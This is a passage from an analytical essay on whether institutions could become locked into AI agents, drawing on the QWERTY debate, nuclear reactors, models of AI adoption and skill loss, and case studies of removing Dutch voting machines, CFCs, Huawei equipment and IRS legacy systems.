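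The same argument applies well to replacing an AI supplier, because a rival company can pay for the conversion and earn the money back in later fees. It applies much less well to a return to human work, because nobody owns human claims handling. An outsourcing firm might offer trained staff, but no company could pay thousands of insurers to rebuild their own departments and then charge the insurers that followed.

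### David's replies

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objects to this line of argument. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David considers the question circular, because it assumes that markets would already have corrected any failure. He also argues that the critics bear the burden of proof, because economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market chose well when a case involves strong network effects or learning.

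David is right that the presumption fails, but that doesn't show that QWERTY was a mistake. McCloskey's question is also better than he allows. An insurer that owns its keyboards and trains its typists would keep much of the gain from a better layout, so its failure to switch is some evidence that the gain is small. The evidence is not conclusive, because typists can take their new skill to another employer. David himself uses this to explain why the Navy ran the experiment and not a business.

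David's most useful reply concerns costs that build up over time. Organisations often repair a flawed system because each repair costs less than starting again. His example is the millennium bug, a fault in older software that stored years as two digits, which he estimated would cost 300 billion dollars to fix. Comparing the old and new systems only at the end leaves out everything users spent along the way.

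An office with an unreliable agent could fall into the same pattern. If returning to human work costs 10 million dollars and each year's repairs cost 3 million, repairing looks sensible whenever the managers expect the current problem to be the last. After four years they have spent 12 million on repairs and still depend on the unreliable agent.

### The light-water reactor

Lock-in can also begin with a single large buyer. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power because of an early lead, not because anyone had shown them to be the best design. These reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction, while other designs use heavy water, or graphite with a gas.

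The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, which needed a compact power source. The civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, used a reactor from the naval programme. American manufacturers later sold light-water plants at fixed prices to win orders, and each new plant added experience with the design. France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors in favour of light water in 1969.

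David (1999) defines a "historical accident" as a decision whose makers gave little weight to the consequences that matter later. The decision need not be random or irrational. The Navy's decision fits this definition because its good reasons for wanting a small reactor had little to do with the price of electricity.

It is much harder to establish whether light water was the wrong choice. David calls it a clear example of a sub-optimal technology but gives no figures. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a related model that Cowan published in 1991, in which every trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about it. They accept that settling too early on the worse technology would in principle be a remediable error, because a planner who values experiments could avoid it. But they point out that a technology's merit depends on how much people have learned about it. They say that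 nobody can prove or refute the similar claim that electric cars would now be better if manufacturers had developed them since 1900.

Reactors offer slightly more evidence than electric cars did, because Canada built heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones, and both kinds ran for decades. Arthur's simplest model predicts that the market will exclude every rival, but these designs survived. Neither was built in numbers comparable to the dominant design, so their costs don't show how they would have performed with equal experience. Although the reactor case is good evidence that one buyer's early choice can shape an industry, it gives little support to the claim that the industry chose badly.

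### Two models of lock-in to AI

Two papers from 2026 carry these ideas over to AI. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who can either check an AI system's work or accept it with little scrutiny. Arthur's payoff becomes

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *r n*

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the cost of the process to the user, and *r* the benefit from each other person who works the same way. Quality may rise at first, but beyond a critical level of adoption it falls, because errors spread and people become worse at judging the results.

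An example with invented numbers shows how this could go unnoticed. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and 100 people delegate. If the quality term *P*/*C* is 50, and the benefit of working like everyone else is also 50, the total payoff is 100. If each further person who delegates reduces the quality term by 0.3, then at 200 people it has fallen to 20, while the benefit of working like everyone else has risen to 100. The total payoff is now 120, so each user has more reason to delegate even though quality relative to cost has fallen by 60 percent.

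Hila assumes the critical level rather than deriving it or estimating it from data. That level marks the point where quality begins to fall, which may be far from the point where people can no longer go back.

Hila describes the collective problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, whatever others do, although everyone would be better off if everyone checked. This differs from lock-in in Arthur's sense because people in a prisoner's dilemma end up delegating from any starting point. A temporary push can move a locked-in market to another stable state, but people in a prisoner's dilemma will stop checking again as soon as enforcement ends. Hila's proposed remedies, such as audits and disclosure rules, would therefore have to be permanent.

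*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) describes lock-in to shallow use. Its main example is software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the notes. A doctor can reject it, use it only to save time on notes, or reorganise appointments around it so that the clinic sees more patients. The largest benefits come only when enough doctors reorganise, because until then the booking system and other staff still follow the old pattern.

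Ercole measures effective adoption as *e* = *x*(G) + γ*x*(P), where *x*(G) is the share of doctors who reorganise, *x*(P) is the share who use the tool only for notes, and γ is the weight given to the second group. As an illustration, suppose γ is 0.2 and the large benefits appear when *e* reaches 0.6. If every doctor uses the tool only for notes, adoption is 100 percent but *e* is only 0.2. To reach 0.6, half the doctors must reorganise while the others keep using the tool for notes.

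The tipping point would then be close to one half, provided that each doctor's share of the benefits outweighs the extra disruption. If only 40 percent reorganise, they face the disruption without the benefits and drift back to shallow use. The clinic therefore has two stable states, one in which doctors have reorganised their work and one in which they use the tool only shallowly. A survey that asks doctors whether they use the tool would show full adoption in both.

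Distrust and social pressure make the trap harder to escape. Doctors may expect the hospital to keep the gains for itself, or find it awkward to work differently from their colleagues. Ercole suggests that whole teams should adopt together and that contracts should fix in advance how the gains are shared.

Shallow use mostly makes a rollback easier. A clinic that still has its old booking system and appointment pattern could switch the software off and lose little more than the time it saved on notes. In Ercole's model, doctors keep the tool because it is worth more to them than it costs, not because they are unable to work without it.

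Irreversibility becomes a risk if the clinic escapes the trap. Ercole assumes that the new way of working becomes less burdensome once enough doctors have reorganised, and remains so even if they later revert, because people have forgotten the old workflows. This makes another attempt at adoption easier. The same forgetting would presumably make it harder to return to the old workflows, but the model does not include this effect. Ercole has also not fitted the model to data, so it does not estimate where the tipping point lies in a real hospital.

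### Where AI agents break the assumptions

In Arthur's model, buyers keep the version they bought and do not receive later improvements. AI suppliers update their models often and withdraw old versions, so customers regularly have to adapt to a new model even if they stay with the same company. Rivals can also overcome a lead by improving. In the worked example, if a new version of B is worth 10 units more to the buyers who already preferred B by 5, they keep choosing B until A leads by more than 30 adopters instead of 10.

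The basic model also leaves out converters, which let users of one technology share the benefits of another. David (1985) mentions an early one, a switch on the Apple IIc computer that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. For AI agents, a layer of software can send the same request to several companies' models, and instructions in ordinary language need less rewriting than program code. If a converter gives users of each technology 80 percent of the benefit from each adopter of the other, the lead A needs in the original example rises from 10 to 50, and with a perfect converter no lead would be enough.

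Both changes make it easier to replace the supplier, but they do little to help an institution return to human work, because switching to a better rival model still leaves the work with AI. Software can convert an agent's records into a form that people can read, but the institution would still need experienced handlers who know what to do with them.

Arthur's buyers also decide one at a time, and David blames "decentralized decision making" for keeping QWERTY in place. In an army or a company, someone can order every unit to change on the same day, and governments have sometimes ordered whole industries to do so. As in the claims office, such an order removes the need to coordinate but not the costs of retraining and rebuilding. Those costs may be larger if everyone pays them at once and competes for the same few instructors.

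A central buyer may also be slower to discover its mistakes. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument relies on competitors and owners who profit from correcting errors, but a public agency loses no customers to a rival agency with a better system. In a dictionary entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) write that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Their case against lock-in is therefore much stronger for insurers than for armies, state schools and public agencies.

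## How were entrenched technologies removed in the past?

Market competition played little part in the four cases in this section. A minister and a court removed voting computers from Dutch polling stations, and a treaty ended most uses of chlorofluorocarbons. The US Congress set out to remove two Chinese suppliers' equipment from telephone networks, and US agencies have spent decades trying to replace software from the 1960s. If a technology became impossible to remove once its adoption share was high enough, the most widespread of these technologies should have been the hardest to remove.

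### Dutch voting computers

In the municipal elections of March 2006, 97.7 percent of Dutch municipalities used voting machines, according to the Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007). Just over two years later, the government decided to use paper ballots nationwide.

*Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes how this happened. Jacobs was a member of the commission. Around June 2006, campaigners founded a group called "We don't trust voting computers" and obtained several machines made by Nedap, the main supplier. On 4 October they showed on national television that someone with access to a machine could swap its program chips and make it miscount undetected. They also showed that a receiver could pick up radio signals from the display, which threatened the secrecy of the vote.

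With a general election seven weeks away, the minister had the chips replaced and suspended a rival touch-screen machine, made by Sdu, that served about 10 percent of voters. Some of the affected districts received spare Nedap machines and others used paper.

The rest of the machines lost their approval a year later. On 27 September 2007 the government announced that it would withdraw its rules for approving voting machines. Four days later a court in Amsterdam decertified every Nedap machine, according to *Netherlands* (2013), a case study by the National Democratic Institute, a US organisation that works on elections abroad. Nedap's appeals failed. The Register (2007) reported that there were 9,000 machines and that the results of the earlier elections would stand.

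The commission preferred paper for its transparency but knew that counting by hand was slow and prone to error, so it did not recommend going back to traditional voting. It proposed that voters choose on a screen, check a printed ballot and put it in a box, and that a scanner then count the ballots. The proposal failed because of the radio signals. According to Jacobs and Pieters, a shielded prototype weighed almost 100 kilograms, and officials would have had to test thousands of printers one by one. At the commission's indicative prices, 10,000 shielded printers and counters would have cost roughly 80 million euros, even after a bulk discount and before any software. In May 2008 the government chose paper. It still wanted to try letting poll workers key the paper votes into a machine, but parliament refused.

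Paper voting was available at once because the remaining 2.3 percent of municipalities still used it. Only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of votes were invalid or blank in places that voted on paper. Counting paper ballots takes little training. The country also holds elections about once a year, so municipalities had months to prepare for each one.

The Election Process Advisory Commission considered booths, boxes and ballot papers fairly cheap. Staffing was the larger burden, since paper voting needs more poll workers and polling stations, and municipalities were already struggling to find both. A Nedap machine cost about 5,000 euros, so 9,000 of them would have cost about 45 million euros new. Municipalities had bought the machines, so they presumably bore most of this loss.

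The Netherlands removed its voting machines completely, but in 2015 the government was again examining electronic voting, this time with a paper trail, according to blog.cyberwar.nl's *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015).

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. In the mid-1980s the world produced about a million tonnes of them a year, and nearly every new household refrigerator and car air conditioner contained them.

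The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened the timetable in 1990 and again in 1992, so that richer countries had to stop by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

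Existing substitutes only partly explain this success. Aerosol makers could use butane and propane, as many American companies had done since the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But in 1987 nobody produced a replacement for use in car air conditioners on an industrial scale. Chemical companies knew of a candidate, HFC-134a, but carmakers had no reason to pay more for it while CFCs were cheaper and legal. The timetable for cutting CFCs gave them a reason to switch. The first large HFC-134a plants opened around 1990, and carmakers in richer countries had switched by the mid-1990s.

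Liebowitz and Margolis expect lock-in to give way when somebody profits from ending it. CFCs fit this pattern because the leading producers could also sell the replacements, but it took a treaty to make the change profitable.

The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and trade of CFCs but let people keep equipment that used them. The owner of a refrigerator from 1988 could run it until it broke. Removal was therefore slow, but few people had to scrap working machines. In richer countries, producers and their customers paid most of the cost. For developing countries, richer governments set up a fund that has approved more than 4 billion dollars since 1991, for CFCs and the other substances the Protocol covers.

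Old foam and equipment still leak CFCs. Emissions of one type, CFC-11, rose again for several years after 2012, and scientists traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. HFC-134a, a substitute for CFCs, is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs too.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment

Equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE made up only a small share of US telephone networks. The largest mobile carriers had mostly avoided it, but some small rural carriers had built much of their networks with it. In 2020, Congress passed a law on national security grounds under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, pays carriers to remove and replace the equipment.

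Carriers submitted reasonable cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), but Congress had provided $1.9 billion. When the FCC approved applications in 2022, it could therefore allocate only 39.5 percent of the approved amounts, which was enough for carriers to start the work but not to finish it.

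Congress closed the gap in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow another 3.08 billion dollars. The FCC then raised the allocations of carriers with up to two million customers to 100 percent of their estimates. It made the first payments from the new money on 8 May 2025, which gave these carriers one year to finish.

By 15 June 2026, five weeks after the deadline, carriers had certified that the work was complete for only 53 of 126 projects, or 42 percent. The FCC had approved 1.49 billion dollars in claims, about 30 percent of the estimated cost. Before the deadline, it had granted 26 companies more time (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*), and in June it gave four more an extension (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). Level 3 Communications, whose applications the FCC had first rejected for lack of money, received less than 30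 percent of its estimated costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

Full funding exposed other obstacles. In the latest progress reports, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent six months earlier. Some blamed competition from other buyers, as one would expect when dozens of companies have the same deadline. About 15 percent reported labour shortages, about 15 percent reported bad weather, and 11 percent had problems with permits or access to sites. The increase overstates how much conditions worsened. Carriers stop filing these reports once they certify completion, so the reports come increasingly from those with the hardest projects. The FCC calculated the latest figures from 80 reports.

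The carriers were replacing one supplier with another, which should be the easiest form of withdrawal, and other companies already sold suitable equipment. But they had to replace hardware at scattered sites while keeping their customers connected. Unlike owners of old refrigerators, they also couldn't wait for the equipment to wear out.

### Old computer systems in the US government

US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology. About 80 percent of that goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to *Information Technology* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reviewed 69 old systems and identified the 11 most in need of replacement, which were 23 to 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses. Both Treasury systems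 on the list depend on assembly code and COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and fewer and fewer people have the skills to maintain them.

GAO had drawn up a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of them, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense (FedScoop, 2025). One of the other seven had no completion date. Two of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list had no modernisation plan, including a 60-year-old system at the Department of Defense.

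The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has one of the longest records of failed attempts to replace an entrenched system. Its Individual Master File is the authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts, and nearly all other IRS systems depend on its output directly or indirectly. The agency abandoned one attempt to replace the file in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, and began another the same year.

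GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) describes the second attempt. By September 2024, the IRS had spent $2 billion on it and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028. One important milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023 after several changes of plan. In March 2025, the agency paused all 23 of its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities. A few months later, it showed GAO a draft framework with nine different initiatives.

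Lack of money does not explain the pause. In 2022 Congress had given the IRS about $4.8 billion for modernisation, available until 2031. In fiscal year 2024 the agency spent $512 million less on the 23 programmes than it had planned, while reporting that most of the programmes' projects were on schedule.

Replacing old software also takes a long time to pay off. A central fund had put about 1.03 billion dollars into 68 federal modernisation projects by June 2025, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Agencies expected 24 of these projects to save a total of 1.06 billion dollars, but so far 11 projects have saved a total of 13.5 million dollars. An agency that looks only a year or two ahead will therefore tend to keep repairing the old system, much as in David's account of the millennium bug.

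### What made removal hard

The table uses the tax file to represent the government systems, because its history is the best documented.

| | Dutch voting computers | CFCs | Huawei and ZTE equipment | US tax master file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the time of the decision | 97.7% of municipalities | Nearly all new refrigerators and car air conditioners | Small nationally, large in some rural networks | The central record for all individual taxpayers |
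| Substitute | Paper, which some municipalities still used | Ready for sprays, not yet for car air conditioners | On sale, but with delays | The agency has to build it |
| Skills | Easy to learn | Mostly within existing trades | Too few installers in some places | Ever fewer people know the old code |
| Who decided | Minister, court and parliament | Many governments, by treaty | Congress and the FCC | The IRS, with money from Congress |
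| Who paid | Probably mostly municipalities | Producers and customers, with aid for developing countries | Federal government, with full funding for most carriers only from 2025 | Federal government |
| Time | 19 months from the television broadcast to the choice of paper | 9 years in richer countries, 23 in developing ones | More than 6 years, unfinished in mid-2026 | 16 years from the second attempt to the pause, unfinished |
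| What remained | No voting computers, but renewed interest in them | Leaks from old products, some illegal production | Equipment in many of the unfinished projects | The old file |

How widely a technology was used does not predict how hard it was to remove. The voting computers and the tax file were both almost universal in their fields, but the computers were gone within two years, while the file is still in use after two attempts to replace it. Huawei and ZTE equipment had by far the smallest national share, yet its removal is years behind schedule.

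The threshold still fails if share is measured inside the organisations that had to do the removing instead of nationally. That measure is reasonable, because a rural carrier that bought everything from Huawei has a share of 100 percent even if Huawei's national share is small. But share inside these organisations was high in all four cases, so it can't explain why some removals went so much better than others.

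The availability of a substitute explains more. The Dutch case is particularly informative because the same government tried two replacements at nearly the same time. Paper ballots worked immediately, but the ballot printer still needed development and never reached a polling station. The replacement of CFCs followed a similar pattern. Sprays could change quickly, but car air conditioners had to wait for new factories, and asthma inhalers kept an exemption for many years after 1996 because drug companies had to develop and test new versions.

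But a substitute can be on sale and still be hard to install. Rural carriers could order equipment from other suppliers, but they also needed crews, permits and delivery slots. The tax agency can easily buy modern programming languages and databases, but it lacks a new system that reproduces decades of tax rules and that all the connected systems can use.

Entrenched technologies are easier to remove when people still know how to do the job without them and how the technologies themselves work. Dutch poll workers could do the old job again with little preparation. Programmers replacing a COBOL system need to understand what its code does, so if the people who know retire first, the system becomes harder to maintain and to replace. The same could happen with an AI agent if its instructions and stored records become the only full account of how an office makes decisions.

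A single authority helps less than one might expect. It made the Dutch removal fast, because nobody had to wait for municipalities to copy each other. In Peterka's substitution model, by contrast, a technology's share would take about 37 years to fall from 97.7 to 50 percent with *r* at −0.1. But governments with very different interests eliminated CFCs by agreement, without a single authority. And the IRS had one leadership with power over the whole project, including the power to stop it. A long removal needs an authority that keeps to its decision through several changes of government, and a treaty with fixed dates may do this better than one agency can.

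The rural carriers needed more money because they could not finish with funding for only 39.5 percent of the cost. But their experience in the year after full funding shows that money alone wasn't enough, and the IRS left part of its budget unspent. The delay in funding probably also made the carriers' work more expensive, as they reported that prices had risen since they made their estimates.

### How much four cases can show

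Four cases are too few to establish which of the five factors (share, substitutes, skills, authority and money) matters most. Even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, and these histories cover at most four. The factors also tend to occur together. Paper ballots were available, easy to use and cheap, so we can't tell from the Dutch case alone which of these advantages made the difference. Comparisons within a case, such as paper against the ballot printer, are more reliable because more of the circumstances stay the same.

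These cases are also not a random sample. The Dutch reversal is well known because it is unusual, and the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded. GAO's lists are instead weighted towards difficult cases, because GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems most in need of modernisation and then chose the worst of those. The replacement of three systems out of ten is therefore weak evidence of how often agencies succeed with ordinary software. Technologies that nobody tried to remove, perhaps because removal looked hopeless, are missing.

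These cases provide better evidence against a general rule than for one. If a technology becomes irremovable above some adoption share, whatever the circumstances, that share must be above 97.7 percent, unless there is a reason not to count the Dutch elections as a counterexample. The Huawei programme shows that removal can be difficult even when the national share is low. Neither case rules out a threshold in something other than share, such as depth of integration or the number of people who can still do the work.

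Of the four removals, only the Dutch one returned the work to people. The other three replaced, or tried to replace, one product or system with another. Dutch poll workers had to count paper ballots, which almost any adult can do after a short briefing, whereas claims handling takes much longer to learn. The speed of the Dutch return is therefore weak evidence of how quickly institutions could take skilled work back from AI agents.

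## Can loss of human skill make a return impossible?

If AI agents do skilled work for long enough, the people who used to do it may forget how. An institution could then have the money and the legal right to remove its agents but have nobody able to do the work.

In Lambiotte's model, skill loss creates the gap between the adoption threshold of 1 and the return threshold of 0.32. The gap follows from a few simple rules about how people learn, forget and copy each other.

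### The rules of the model

Each person has a skill *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the value of the work they produce alone. AI-assisted work is worth *b*, whatever the user's skill. Someone who starts with no skill and works without AI for a time *t* reaches

*s*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

where λ is the speed of learning.

From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person may switch, and is more likely to do so if the colleague's work is better. At the model's default settings, people have a 70 percent chance of copying a colleague whose work is worth 0.5 more than their own and a 30 percent chance of copying one whose work is worth 0.5 less, so they often make mistakes.

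The unit of time is the average interval between one person's decisions about whether to use AI, and λ is 0.2 per unit. If people make this decision about once a week, a complete beginner reaches 63 percent of full skill after five weeks of practice.

### Why the two thresholds differ

Suppose everyone is an expert and one person tries AI. That person's work is worth *b*, and everyone else's is worth 1. If *b* is above 1, colleagues copy the AI user more often than the AI user switches back, so AI use spreads; if *b* is below 1, AI use dies out. Nobody has lost any skill at this point, so skill loss doesn't affect the adoption threshold.

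Suppose that everyone has used AI for so long that they have no skill left, and one person stops using it. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. The holdout's work is worthless at first but improves with practice. Meanwhile, the holdout keeps meeting colleagues whose work is worth *b*, and may rejoin them at any time. Any colleague who copies the holdout also starts from zero.

Like an infection, work without AI therefore spreads only if each holdout converts, on average, more than one colleague before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this condition holds exactly when the holdout's skill, averaged over the whole time they hold out, is greater than *b*.

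At *b* = 0.6, the model's formula gives an average skill of about 0.26, and each holdout converts about 0.57 colleagues. A hundred holdouts would convert 57 people, who would convert 33 more, and so on until there were no new converts. If *b* is lower, holdouts are less tempted to give up and have more time to learn. The return threshold is *b* = 0.32, where their average skill equals *b*. In simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the holdouts' chance of winning over the population disappeared as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

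### Relearning and forgetting

The speed of relearning sets the return threshold because it determines how skilled holdouts become before they give up. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so a smaller decline in the value of AI is enough to bring them back.

The speed of forgetting doesn't affect this threshold, because a holdout in a fully reliant population starts from zero whether the skill took two months or two years to disappear.

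The speed of forgetting matters earlier, while some people still work without AI. At *b* = 0.6, the critical adoption share is 59 percent. It rises to 71 percent if people forget half as fast and falls to 48 percent if they forget twice as fast. Lambiotte concludes that training for people who return to unaided work should raise the return threshold. Tools that keep their users mentally engaged would delay lock-in without changing the threshold.

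The conclusion about engaging tools depends on the assumption that AI users eventually lose all their skill. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* instead includes a minimum below which skill does not fall. If users keep half of their skill, a holdout starts with a skill of 0.5 and attracts colleagues much sooner. At the settings that produce the paper's thresholds of 0.79 and 0.96, its approximate condition implies that hysteresis disappears once AI users retain more than about 47 percent of full skill. A tool that makes people practise could therefore remove the problem if it stops skill loss partway, but would only postpone it if skill still falls slowly to zero. Neither paper has data on which happens with AI agents.

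### The same adoption, opposite outcomes

In a hypothetical large workforce, 70% of people use AI, 60% are experts, and the other 40% have no skill. AI-assisted work is worth 0.6. These figures do not determine what happens next.

Suppose 70 people in a workforce of 100 use AI, and 60 of the 100 are experts. According to the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to simulations, the outcome depends on how many of the experts work without AI. If 30 of them do, the workforce goes back to working without AI. If only 9 do, everyone ends up using AI.

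A non-user's skill has about three times as much influence on the outcome as an AI user's. Colleagues can see a skilled non-user's good work and copy it. An AI user's skill has no visible effect until they stop using AI, and it fades in the meantime. A manager who wants to keep a return possible should therefore care who still practises, which an average test score for the whole staff would not show.

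### How long a temporary advantage must last

A supplier might offer AI at a low price for a limited time. To model this, Lambiotte raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 in a population that mostly worked without AI, and later lowered it back to 0.6. In this version, people made 2 percent of their decisions at random, so someone was always trying the less popular way of working.

When the advantage lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI. At 16 units, 30 percent did, and at 17 units all of them did. If people reconsider weekly, 17 units are about four months.

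The boundary between 15 and 17 time units is sharp partly because the simulation used a large population of identical people who experiment fairly often. When people chose at random in only 0.5 percent of decisions, the critical duration rose to about 24 units and varied more from run to run. When people forgot at a quarter of the default speed, it was about 37 units. "Stayed" means that the population remained in a state for the 400 time units simulated after the advantage ended, because chance would eventually move any finite population out of either state.

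Loss of skill is a switching cost that builds up only as people use AI, so a low introductory price could lock in users who would have refused the same service at its later price.

### When a manager can order a return

In the model, people are identical and equally likely to meet one another, so there are no teams or departments. Lambiotte has not calibrated it to data. Both states could also persist (bistability) under other copying rules, but the thresholds changed. The gap between the thresholds narrowed when skilled people gained more from AI than unskilled people did. In one version, it fell from 0.24 to 0.05 when full skill added 0.4 to the value of AI-assisted work.

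Suppose a manager orders everyone to stop using AI when *b* is 0.6 and nobody has any skill left. By the model's learning equation, their work is worthless on the first day but better than AI-assisted work after 4.6 weeks. After about 11 weeks, their total output since the order has caught up with what they would have produced with AI. A population that would never go back on its own could therefore return within three months, as long as somebody coordinated the return and the institution could survive the first few weeks.

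The result is very different if skills take years to build. *The Capability Transfer* uses the same learning equation, also with a rate of 0.2, but per year. The same order would then leave output below the AI level for 4.6 years, and the institution would need about 11 years to make up the loss, which is longer than most companies could wait.

Both time scales may be realistic for different people. According to *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, studies suggest that unused cognitive skills halve within weeks or months. The slower rate describes a junior employee becoming a senior one. A former expert can probably relearn the work after a year away faster than a beginner can learn it. Going back might therefore take weeks while the veterans are still employed, but years once they have retired.

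### What other models add

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* adds crowding, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. Hysteresis appears only if skill loss has a stronger effect than crowding. Crowding may be strong for advertisements or short stories, but it is probably weak for insurance claims, because a correct decision loses no value when another insurer makes the same one.

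The paper also finds that a return is easier when people keep the same way of working for a long time, because those who work without AI then remain experts. If everyone had the average skill, the return and adoption thresholds would be much further apart, at 0.33 and 0.92. The disadvantage is that the population can split into experts and people who depend on AI. For an institution, this split may be better than no split, because the remaining experts could teach the others.

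*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) describes how a person can become trapped in dependence on a tool even with no colleagues to copy. As people's competence falls, they rely more on the tool and practice less. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent once the tool's availability exceeds about 38 percent of its maximum, compared with about 87 percent for a well-trained person. Competence returns only when availability falls to a much lower level.

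Krakauer also considers how much of a tool's workings users can reconstruct in their minds. A map leaves people with knowledge they can use without it, whereas satellite navigation gives instructions without showing how it chose the route. In the model, even experts eventually lose their skill if the tool is opaque enough. An AI agent that issues a claims decision without a traceable calculation would be closer to satellite navigation. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect because it comes from correlations in aviation rather than an experiment that raises and then lowers access to a tool.

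The most pessimistic model is in Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They assume that people need some existing skill in order to learn more. If *H* is human capability and the AI has been switched off completely, their equation becomes

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)

where α is the speed of learning. With *H* near zero, learning is about a hundred times slower than α would suggest. Park and colleagues conclude that recovery takes on the order of 100/α and that dependence is practically irreversible.

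Their own equation implies a recovery about 20 times faster than the figure they give. Each gain in skill speeds up the next, so a person who starts from zero reaches half of full capability after about 4.6/α, compared with 0.7/α under Lambiotte's learning rule. Relearning is therefore six to seven times slower in their model than under Lambiotte's rule, which could still matter a great deal.

Park and colleagues also report a critical level of AI capability of about 0.85, where 1 means as good as a human expert. In their simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 when AI is below that level and falls to 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90. By their measure, which averages scores on tests such as a medical licensing exam, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. These scores compare AI with people on exam questions, so they do not show how well AI can replace people at work. They also estimated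 the speed of forgetting in each of four fields from a single observed decline, and any forgetting rule of this kind can be made to fit one number.

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI use as a contagion. In its model, people move between not using AI, using it and depending on it, and beyond a critical point a small increase in adoption can cause a rapid shift towards dependence. These models all show that lock-in through skill loss is possible. Their agreement is weak evidence that it will happen, because each assumes that using AI erodes skill and that lower skill makes AI more attractive.

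### Firms that stop training juniors

A firm can also lose a skill without any individual forgetting it, if its experts retire and nobody has learned enough to replace them. *The Capability Transfer* models a firm in which juniors do routine work and seniors do work that requires judgment. AI takes over a growing share of the routine work, and juniors can become seniors only by practising unaided on the work AI does not yet cover.

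In the model, a junior with skill *S* needs

*T* = 5 × ln((1 − *S*)/0.1)

years of unaided practice to reach the senior level, which is set at 0.9. In 2022 the average junior's skill is 0.73, so this takes about five years. By 2035 it has fallen to 0.39 in the main scenario, and the training takes nine years. The formula assumes that practice alone is enough, without the instructors that the claims office needed.

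The table compares the main scenario with two others. In one, the firm gives juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do unaided. In the other, the tools are agents that staff can delegate more work to.

| | Main scenario | Juniors get unaided work | More capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wage bill by 2035 | −21% | −23% | −40% |
| New seniors per year in 2035, relative to 2022 | 36% | 59% | 0% |
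| Work lost for lack of skill, 2035 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Work lost for lack of skill, 2050 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 26.4% |

Giving juniors work to do without AI costs the firm more at first but less later, so a manager whose bonus depends on results over the next three years has little reason to do it.

The shortage becomes more serious when the work changes. The paper simulates a shock in 2040, such as a new regulatory regime, that makes a quarter of the firm's work unfamiliar to the AI. In the main scenario, the firm still cannot do 16 percent of its work properly in 2052. The AI supplier eventually learns the tasks that many firms share, but this firm has too few experts left to handle the ones specific to it.

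These percentages depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI learns new tasks and how much skill a senior needs, which the author could not measure. Some evidence supports the first step, in which firms hire fewer juniors. According to US payroll data cited in *The Capability Transfer*, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to the business cycle, so AI may explain only part of such gaps. Firms can also choose to hire more juniors, and IBM announced that it would triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

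### Do skills fade when people use AI?

People forget skills they stop using. Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would do worse than about 92 percent of people who had just finished training. Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. But these people had stopped practising entirely, whereas many AI users still do part of the work themselves.

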